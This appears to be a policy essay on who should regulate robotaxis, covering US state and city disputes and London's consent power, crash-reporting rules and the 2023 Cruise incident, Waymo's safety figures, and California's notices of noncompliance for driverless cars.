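Some of these bills would also have reduced cities' power. Oregon's bill would have created a state permit and taken effective control away from cities while Portland was still writing its own rules. BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote* (2026) reported that 60 people testified against it and 14 in favour. Missouri's bill would have barred local governments from blocking or regulating the vehicles. It passed the state's House, but the Senate never took a final vote.

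No ballot measure on robotaxis seems to have gone to voters in 2026. Colorado's legislature considered letting the state's voters decide whether to ban driverless lorries, but removed that provision from the bill, according to Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks*.

Congress could overrule all of these decisions. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked it for a voluntary national programme with power to pre-empt state law, "to avoid a patchwork of State laws", according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The SELF DRIVE bill would restrict state and local rules and stop states from requiring crash reports that a new federal database already covered. In FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), the lawyer Adam Raviv said the bill would slice the patchwork "to tatters". Governors, state legislators, mayors and counties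 responded together in the National Governors Association's *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*, asking Congress to preserve their role in keeping their own roads safe.

### San Francisco and San Diego

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport officials had opposed the expansion, and its fire chief had complained that stalled cars were getting in the way of fire crews. But the city could only file objections, like any member of the public.

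Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 public comments that the commission received on paid driverless service in the city. Nordhoff first read the comments to identify themes, then used a program to count the sentences containing at least two of a theme's keywords. The most common themes were dangerous encounters with the cars and the lack of a driver to make eye contact with, with 76 sentences each. Blocked traffic had 52, cars that disabled people could not use had 51, and privacy had 42. The lack of any public say in the decision had 25, and drivers' jobs had 19.

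These counts are rough, since the program found no sentences about illegal driving, yet Nordhoff quotes people who saw cars run a stop sign and park at a bus stop. People who write to a regulator are also more likely to object than their neighbours, and few of the commenters had ridden in the cars, so the comments are poor evidence of what San Francisco as a whole wanted. They are better evidence of what was happening on its streets, because most of the commenters had encountered the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers.

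Later events supported the city's warnings on that subject. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. That month robotaxis stalled in the crowds after San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks, and removing some of them took three to four hours. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who has supported the technology, then wrote to the state's transportation secretary, asking the state to make companies share live data with the city and prove by testing that their cars can handle large events, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. A state law signed in September will require companies to notify local governments of system-wide failures, but most of it takes effect only in July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements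 For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

In 2024 the councils of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Oakland backed SB 915, a California bill to let local governments regulate driverless cars, according to the Teamsters (2024). The bill did not become law.

Two years later, on 15 January 2026, the board of San Diego's public transit agency voted 12 to 1 to oppose Waymo's expansion without local regulation and to protest to the state (KPBS, *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego*, 2026). The CPUC approved the expansion in August anyway. The city council's own resolution of 14 September, reported in Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026), is not binding. It asked the state to restore local control, and asked operators to cut empty driving, keep loading zones free and site charging depots away from homes and schools (KPBS, *San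 Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Two months later, a Waymo car backed through the crossing gates of a San Diego trolley line. The transit agency could investigate but had to take its findings to the state. Sean Elo-Rivera, the councillor who leads the campaign for local control, has begun preliminary talks with two state legislators about giving local governments more authority, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

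San Diego has one indirect means of control through the regional airport authority, a separate agency that issues permits for ground transport. The council wants the authority to keep robotaxis out of the airport. Most of the local economists who answered Mass Transit's *Should the San Diego airport ban robotaxis?* opposed a ban. One of them, James Hamilton, suggested giving the cars their own pick-up stations and charging them more than other taxis. He would take the cars' success on those terms as a sign that passengers valued them.

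### Minneapolis and St Paul

Minnesota's legislature had not settled the matter, so Minneapolis could try to. On 1 October 2026 its council voted 7 to 6 to require a city licence for driverless ride services and a "human safety monitor" in every car. The monitor would have to hold a driver's licence, have immediate access to the steering and brakes, and earn at least the minimum wage. No other American city had such a rule, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*.

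Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day, calling it a "backdoor ban". In a letter quoted by FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), Frey said that local governments should have a role, but that this ordinance did not address kerbs, emergency response, traffic enforcement, insurance or data reporting. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported that the council tried to override the veto on 15 October but got only seven of the nine votes it needed. Supporters promised to try again.

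One objection in Minneapolis was that the council had not waited for its own research. In neighbouring St Paul, the council voted 7 to 0 on 14 October to have its planning commission study the cars' effects on jobs, public transport, disabled people, emergency services and privacy, and recommend rules before any company starts commercial service. The commission must take evidence from transport workers, disability advocates and safety officials, according to Mass Transit's *St. Paul seeks study of autonomous vehicles like Waymo*. But the study has no deadline, and a company could launch before it is finished.

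### Washington, DC

Washington is not part of any state, so its council can make the choices that a state legislature makes elsewhere, though Congress can overrule it. Current law allows companies to test self-driving cars only with a person behind the wheel. In May 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, introduced a bill to permit paid driverless rides. Companies would have had to submit plans for power cuts and for dealing with emergency crews, and pay a tax of 15 cents a mile to discourage driving without passengers.

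The committee heard 81 witnesses on 13 July, according to WTOP News' *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026). Allen then rewrote the bill to cap the fleet at 200 cars per company and 800 in all, and to give Uber and Lyft drivers the right to bargain collectively. He argued that the cars would become common anyway, so it made sense "to regulate them on our terms", according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026).

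On 12 November the committee split 3 to 3, which defeated the bill. *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* (Ibrahim, 2026) lists mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George among the opponents. She said the city "cannot be a guinea pig". Nordhoff used a similar phrase as a keyword for complaints about consent in San Francisco. According to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, the opponents told the committee they would eventually like to see the cars in the city but wanted more work on motorcades, protests, pedestrians and labour rights.

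The first law that applies to driverless taxis determines which side must later win a majority. Washington's existing law requires a driver, so a tied vote kept driverless taxis out. In Denver, driverless taxis stay on the road unless the state legislature acts.

### London's consent power

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act created a permit for driverless passenger services, and the scheme opened on 15 May 2026. A national agency, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, grants the permits, but it cannot grant one for London unless Transport for London (TfL), which answers to the elected mayor, consents. TfL itself licenses ordinary taxis and minicabs.

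No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by early September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Wayve's cars on Uber still carry a driver because they use the older route, under which TfL licenses the car as a minicab and the driver is legally responsible throughout the journey.

The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, examined the new power in October. Its Transport Committee points out in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that TfL has no say over testing and only one chance to influence a permit. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide but has given no date. The committee wants that guidance to require clear plans on data sharing, wheelchair access, passenger safety and emergency services, and ultimately wants the government to hand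 licensing to TfL. Its members were also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's roads.

London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants to limit the number of robotaxis, but the consent power only lets Transport for London (TfL) approve a service or refuse it, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. If TfL approves a service, it has no direct control over the size of the fleet.

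The committee wants a higher safety standard than the national one, which is that of a "careful and competent" driver. The industry group techUK argued in reply that if London diverged, other transport authorities would follow and the national system would fragment. It accepted that local consent gives London control over "questions that are properly local".

### The case for deciding locally

People who live on a street bear most of the danger, noise and delay that robotaxis bring, while the revenue goes to a company that may be based elsewhere. City staff also know things a state regulator does not, such as which junction floods, where parades go and how fire crews reach a particular block. The best evidence for this argument comes from San Francisco, which pointed to interference with emergency crews in 2023, three years before the federal regulator described it as a pattern.

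Local knowledge has mattered less where councils had the power to decide. The Minneapolis ordinance focused on the person in the car and left out most of the street problems Frey listed. In Washington, the bill with rules on emergencies, empty driving and service to every neighbourhood failed. Supporters of local control can fairly answer that San Diego's resolution addressed such matters, and that few cities have had the chance to write detailed rules.

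A city's decision also affects people who live elsewhere. Sandra Neuzil, who is legally blind and testified for Washington's bill, lives in Fairfax County, Virginia, and travels into the city for work and volunteering, but she cannot vote for the council that turned the bill down. State governments represent more of the people who cross city boundaries, so a state that pre-empts its cities may still be acting democratically. The objection to Colorado's law is that the state took the decision away from Denver and then left the company to certify itself.

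### The case against

Companies and federal officials most often warn that local rules would create a patchwork. How much a patchwork burdens companies depends on what the rules require. A robotaxi already needs a map of each city, so adding closed streets or loading zones changes little. But if one city requires different equipment or a higher standard of driving than the next, companies could have to redesign and retest the car. The case for national rules is much stronger for equipment and driving standards, also because people deserve the same protection in every city.

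Opponents also say that local refusals lead to deaths. Ibrahim cites Waymo's own figures and research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The institute found that Waymo's cars have 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Its research makes it hard to dismiss the safety benefit as company publicity.

Suppose the 800 cars in Washington had each driven 50,000 miles a year, or 40 million miles in all. At the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering that distance would be involved in about one death every two years. Even if the robotaxis had no fatal crashes, a year's delay would therefore add about half a death on average. The figure would be lower if nearly half the miles were empty, as in California, because an empty trip doesn't replace anyone's driving. More people would be injured, and a delay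 would also postpone the larger fleet that might follow. Still, the harm from delay under the cap is far smaller than the national totals in RAND's model suggest.

Disabled people have testified on both sides. In Washington, several told the council that drivers had illegally refused to carry their guide or service dogs, according to FOX 5 DC's *Debate over autonomous vehicles heads to DC Council*. Others said that autistic passengers would be more comfortable without a stranger driving. Wheelchair users gain much less, because the robotaxis now in service generally cannot carry someone who stays in a wheelchair. Cassie Wilson, a wheelchair user who works for an Oregon campaign group, told legislators that the alternative services Waymo refers passengers to are unusable or unreliable. A ban hurts autistic passengers and people with service dogs, while pre-emption can prevent a city from requiring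 wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

### Drivers' jobs

Much of the opposition in Minneapolis and Washington came from people who drive for a living. Crystal Middleton, a security officer in Washington, told the council about spending five or six hours driving for Uber and Lyft after a nine-hour shift to pay for groceries and a phone. Washington has about 35,000 gig workers, according to Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026). London has more than 120,000 taxi and minicab drivers. They and their unions are "locked out" of the decisions, according to LabourList's *‘Driverless technology has to serve the public interest’* (2026).

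Unions say that Waymo took nearly 30 per cent of San Francisco's ride-hailing market in 20 months and that drivers' pay has already fallen in most cities with robotaxis. Both claims come from a campaign press release quoted in WTOP News' *Future of driverless vehicles, robotaxis to be debated by DC Council* (2026). Waymo told the DC Council that its local workforce could grow from dozens to hundreds, which would be a small fraction of the city's gig workers.

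Opponents of job protection compare drivers with workers whom earlier machines replaced. Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026) argued that the logic of protecting drivers' jobs would also have outlawed farm machinery and cash machines. A Lyft manager told the council that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, whereas Frey compared drivers to lift operators, whose jobs disappeared. The two comparisons imply different futures for Middleton. Neither settles who should pay if the jobs disappear, which is a proper question for an elected council.

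Councils have tried two ways of protecting drivers. The Minneapolis rule would have removed the saving that makes a robotaxi worth running, so it would probably have kept companies out and created few jobs for monitors. Passengers who want a car without a driver would have lost that option. Washington's original bill allowed the cars but charged the companies, partly to retrain drivers. Its fees came to $6 million for a three-year permit. For a fleet of 200 cars, that is $10,000 per car per year, or 20 cents a mile if each car drives 50,000 miles a year, on top of the 15-cent tax. A fee that high could also keep smaller companies out, but a council can lower it after seeing its effects, and riders can still choose a driverless car in the meantime.

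### Veto, consent or consultation

A city with a veto can make companies bargain, and Allen's bill offered drivers much more by November than it had in May. A veto's weakness is that its users don't have to say what would change their minds. The three councillors who defeated the bill named their concerns, but neither companies nor blind passengers learned what rules would have won a fourth vote. A narrow majority, or half a committee, can block a service indefinitely this way.

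Consultation avoids that problem and keeps a single set of rules for the whole state, but it may achieve little. In California, objections from San Francisco's officials and San Diego's transit agency did not stop the approvals. The state could strengthen consultation at little expense by requiring the CPUC to answer each local objection in writing and reopen a permit when a predicted problem occurs. Under that rule, San Francisco's complaints about emergency crews would have led to a review long before its mayor had to write a letter.

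A consent power with published tests lies between the two. If TfL published its tests, a company would know what to fix, and Londoners could check whether TfL had applied them. The tests should cover what varies from place to place, such as kerb space, emergency access, miles driven empty, wheelchair service and fleet size, and leave the standard of driving to Parliament. Consent would also have to expire unless renewed, because a city cannot judge the effect of 800 cars from an application to run the first 50. London has no published tests, and no applicant there has finished the first stage, so nobody yet knows whether consent works better in practice than a veto.

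## What must operators tell the public?

A city that wants to judge robotaxis by their empty miles or how often they block fire engines needs figures that only the operators hold. American law makes companies report some crashes, and California asks for more. Britain has passed a law but not the detailed rules.

### Reports and deadlines

The main American rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It requires companies to report crashes that meet set criteria for injury or damage if automated driving software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. Makers of Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise, have to report only the more serious crashes.

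| Rule | What companies report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order, serious crashes | A death, a hospital trip, a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, a fired airbag, a towed vehicle | 5 days | Most fields |
| Federal order, lesser crashes | Damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the next month | Most fields |
| California DMV | Any injury or damage during testing | 10 days | The crash report |
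| California CPUC | Trips, miles and stops by passenger services | Quarterly | A redacted version |
| Britain | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | An annual ministerial report |

The federal order was stricter until June 2025. Companies had one day to report a crash that caused a death or hospital trip or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and they had to report every driverless crash, however slight. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* says the agency relaxed the deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised a separate change that ended reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a towed car. NHTSA also dropped the zip code from the form, then restored it in September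 2025.

In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of reporting. NHTSA estimates that the work will take the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, roughly ten full-time jobs.

### What stays inside the company

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written account of the crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that companies had redacted at least part of nearly all the written accounts from 2021 to 2024 and had blacked out some completely.

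Tesla used to withhold parts of its crash reports. Fuller versions appeared in 2026 and suggested that a remote employee had been driving in at least two of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, and the other hit a barricade at a building site at about 9 mph. Each had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Residents of Austin could not have learned from the earlier versions that a person, not the software, may have been steering.

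The federal reports leave out other information. Only a physical impact counts as a crash, so companies do not have to report a car that stops a few centimetres from a child. California's DMV proposed in 2025 to collect data on hard braking and immobilised cars, which would capture some near misses. The federal order does not require companies to report how often remote agents step in, a figure that seven companies refused to give Senator Markey. Companies also do not have to disclose the weights and braking thresholds in their software.

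Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government demand safety data as a condition of authorisation. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or to mislead them. Ministers have not yet decided how much of that data the public will see.

Waymo went to court in January 2022 to keep parts of its application for a California driverless permit secret. Someone had requested the application under the state's public records law. The DMV released a copy with Waymo's redactions, and when the requester objected, it told Waymo that it would release the full text unless a court stopped it. The redacted passages covered how the cars handle certain conditions, when they hand control to a person, and how Waymo deals with collisions. Waymo argued that rivals would profit from these details and that companies would hesitate to invest in California if the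 state released their trade secrets. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo in February.

DMV officials had read Waymo's answers, so the company was still accountable to them. But the public could not tell whether the officials had asked hard questions or accepted weak answers. That arrangement also depends on companies telling regulators the whole truth, which Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, failed to do the following year.

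### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began its usual response to a minor crash, which was to pull over. As it did so, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

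Cruise's first statement to the press described the car's hard braking and left out the dragging. By the next morning employees had seen video of it, but the company did not correct the statement. Cruise staff met officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that day and tried to play the full video. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, poor internet connections probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew of it. The DMV maintained that it had seen only footage ending at the car's first stop, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and the CPUC did not receive the full video until 19 October.

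On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, then recalled 950 of them to change what the software does after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November. In its report, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

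The penalties took another year. Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days of silence, and paid NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The three payments came to about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

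The case weakens one of NHTSA's reasons for giving companies five days. Cruise contacted officials quickly and directly but left out the worst part. Its engineers could correct the software fault with an update, but regulators had no copy of the video, so they could not check the company's account. A rule requiring companies to hand over the complete recording, instead of playing it in a meeting, would have settled what officials saw.

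### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo publishes much more than the law requires. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from its published rates.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
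|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo builds the human baseline from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. Without this last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

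The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Its figures therefore do not show whether the cars would meet Britain's "careful and competent" driver test. They also do not cover freeways, where California barred the cars in November after some drove into a closed construction zone.

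Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with newer human-driven cars, it had 86 and 90 per cent fewer. These percentages rest on just nine property claims and two injury claims against Waymo, and Waymo employees helped write the Swiss Re study.

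### Independent checks and criticism

In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed that analysis by outsiders would be more credible, but said no one had "picked up the baton". Teoh and colleagues have since done such an analysis. They read the reports of 736 driverless and supervised test crashes and counted those that at least two of the three researchers thought a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent met this standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

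IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 per cent in Austin, where there were few crashes. The San Francisco result probably understates Waymo's advantage because its cars drove mostly in the dense city, while the human baseline covered the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own baseline corrects for this, but outsiders might reasonably trust the cruder one because Waymo did not design it.

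A further complication is that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the federal reports and compared several companies' driverless crashes with human crashes above a similar level of severity. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the human crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. The comparison covers only how bad crashes are once they happen, so Waymo's overall safety advantage cannot be discounted by 42 per cent. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

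Jang also found that the companies' written accounts omit important facts. In at least 20 of the 112 crashes where the form recorded a fired airbag, the account did not mention it. Researchers who rely on the accounts will therefore miss some serious crashes.

These rates can be calculated only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. No federal rule requires companies to report it, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that other companies do not share theirs. Without mileage, a crash count can make a fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

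### Why deaths are hard to assess

Americans suffered 1.19 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) to show that it is safer than human drivers.

Waymo has passed that distance. It reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, which implies a total of about 360 million by early December. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reported that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that September, fell, and died after another car hit them and drove off.

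After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and after two it becomes about 6.3. With two deaths, Waymo would need about 525 million miles. Two deaths is fewer than the 4.3 or so that human drivers would have had over 360 million miles, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 19 per cent of the time.

Waymo's cars do not seem to have caused either death. If a regulator ignored both, the fleet would already have passed the test, but the regulator would also have to remove blameless drivers from the figures for human drivers. Counting both deaths is slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts a death in a two-car crash once and spreads it over the miles of both cars, while this method assigns the whole death to Waymo. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which differ from the city streets where Waymo does most of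 its driving. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Critics have had to revise their estimates as the fleet has grown. When Waymo gave 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death. Stricter tests still take much longer. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) estimates that showing half the human death rate, with a safety margin of two, would take about 844 million miles without a death. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues for billions, in many kinds of places.

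All these totals also combine miles driven by different versions of the software. Waymo notes that most of its miles are recent, but a major update could still introduce a fault that would not show up in data from earlier miles.

### Mileage and shared data

The easiest improvement would be to make every company report its miles. Teoh and colleagues want monthly figures for each location that separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want one record per crash, standard codes for damage and injuries, and a ban on blacking out a company's whole description of a crash. Waymo supports fuller reporting, and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but the legislation has stalled in Congress. NHTSA is spending $5 million on a three-year consortium of experts and companies that will gather data for driving standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes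 Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mutual Benefit* that testing on public roads is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. Medical researchers face a similar problem with unconscious patients, and American rules let them proceed if they consult the community and publish their results. Goedicke and colleagues propose that companies give detailed data on crashes, near-crashes and disengagements (moments when the software stops driving) to a trusted body, which would share it. They compare this to the public database of deaths and malfunctions linked to medical devices, from which competitors can also learn. Their advice on how to share the data draws on existing platforms in similar transport industries.

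In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a related argument that a drug company cannot escape the rules on trials by pointing out that patients would have died of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. The comparison with drug trials is strongest for test cars and weaker for a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles, although each new city and major update brings back some of the uncertainty.

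### The companies' objections

Tesla has complained that the federal crash data mislead consumers. In December 2024, Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relayed a report that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the crash-reporting order, calling it "excessive" data collection. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes companies had reported, but it also had more cars with driver assistance on the road than its rivals and collected more data from them. The objection is fair, and the answer is to publish miles driven alongside crashes, so that a company does not look dangerous merely because its fleet is large.

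Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold software than mileage. Waymo has published its miles for years and still leads the American market. Software that recognises cyclists costs a great deal to develop, and a rival could copy it if it were published. But a regulator can learn that a car passes cyclists at 1.5 metres without the operator publishing its code.

Security and privacy also justify some limits on disclosure. A full account of what confuses the sensors could help someone stop a car on purpose, and crash videos show bystanders' faces. A trusted body could publish the counts, let approved researchers study the recordings under supervision, and keep known weaknesses secret until the company has fixed them. Secrecy should then end, because otherwise companies could hide any embarrassing fault by calling it a security risk.

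### Audits, safety cases and open code

Auditors can examine material that companies will not publish. Waymo says an independent auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. A public audit would need to do more than compare a company with its industry, because industry practice is in dispute. The regulator should choose the auditor and the questions, and publish the findings, including any failures.

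Waymo also explains publicly how it builds its safety case. If companies published the safety cases themselves, with the thresholds and test results, outsiders could compare what a company considered acceptable before a crash with what happened. Companies might respond by writing vaguer documents, but a regulator could reduce that risk by requiring specific numbers and keeping a confidential annex for details that rivals could copy.

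MIT Media Lab's *A Future-Forward Proposal for a System of Streets and Autonomous Vehicles* would require companies to publish all the code that makes driving decisions, so anyone could check whether it follows the public's priorities. It would also require tests of the cars' behaviour, for example whether they stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. Publishing the code would have exposed Tesla's rolling-stop rule, which had seven readable conditions. It would reveal much less about an end-to-end neural network, which contains no such rules. The public would learn more about those systems from the behaviour tests, and companies could keep their code private.

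## What happens when a driverless car breaks the rules?

A regulator that learns of a violation from a company's report or a police officer needs some way to make the company correct it. For human drivers, that is usually a traffic ticket. Before July 2026, police in California could not ticket a driverless car. They can now issue something closer to a formal complaint than a fine.

### Why a ticket needed a driver

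Early one Saturday in September 2025, police in San Bruno, a city south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and found nobody at the wheel. According to the Associated Press, the department wrote online that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", and officers told Waymo about the "glitch" instead of issuing a ticket.

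California law kept police from ticketing robotaxis. A ticket for a moving violation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. A robotaxi has no driver. The DMV could suspend the company's permit, but that would be a drastic response to one illegal U-turn. Arizona and Texas changed their laws so that police could cite robotaxis, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. In 2024, California passed a law telling the DMV to design a new way to handle violations.

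### Notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, or gives it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. The DMV reviews the incident and decides what the company must correct. If violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit.

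The notice itself carries no fine. The Teamsters objected that this treats companies more gently than human drivers, whom police can fine or even charge. Koopman, however, argues in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, while a documented record of violations lets the DMV act on a pattern instead of a single incident.

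San Francisco's parking tickets support Koopman's point about fines. Waymo's cars received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first 200 days of 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 total nearly $1 million, or about $120 a ticket. At this year's pace, they cost Waymo roughly 5 cents for each ride it gives in California. The fines did not stop illegal parking, though the figures can't show whether they reduced it, because the fleet grew quickly over the same period.

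A record is useful only if it is complete and somebody acts on it. The DMV receives each notice from the company it concerns, although the department suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 partly because Cruise had misrepresented a crash. Police could send the DMV a copy directly. The DMV's memo also does not provide for publishing the notices, and the department does not seem to have released a count, so residents of San Bruno cannot easily find out how many notices their police have issued or what the DMV did about them. Dave Cortese, a Democratic state senator from San Jose, doubted that the rules would change much in the short term, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

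### Cars that block emergency crews

The July rules gave emergency officials more immediate powers. Companies must answer their calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also send a "geofencing directive" for an area on the map, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. A fire chief no longer has to get stalled cars moved one at a time. However, the directive works only if the cars can still drive themselves away, and many could not do so promptly in the San Francisco blackout.

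The federal response was more limited. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA described a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, including by driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. It called on developers to make fixing this a priority and said it would keep using its enforcement powers against those that did not. A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced in August would require NHTSA to write a binding rule within two years, but The Legal 500 considered the bill unlikely to advance in the current Congress.

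California's legislature went further with Senate Bill 1246, which Cortese introduced and Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. It will require companies to:

- send a local technician at once when a car is immobilised or blocks traffic or emergency access
- employ only remote drivers who are in the United States and hold a licence valid in California
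- give the DMV quarterly records of immobilised cars, obstructions and response times, from which the DMV must publish statistics for each manufacturer

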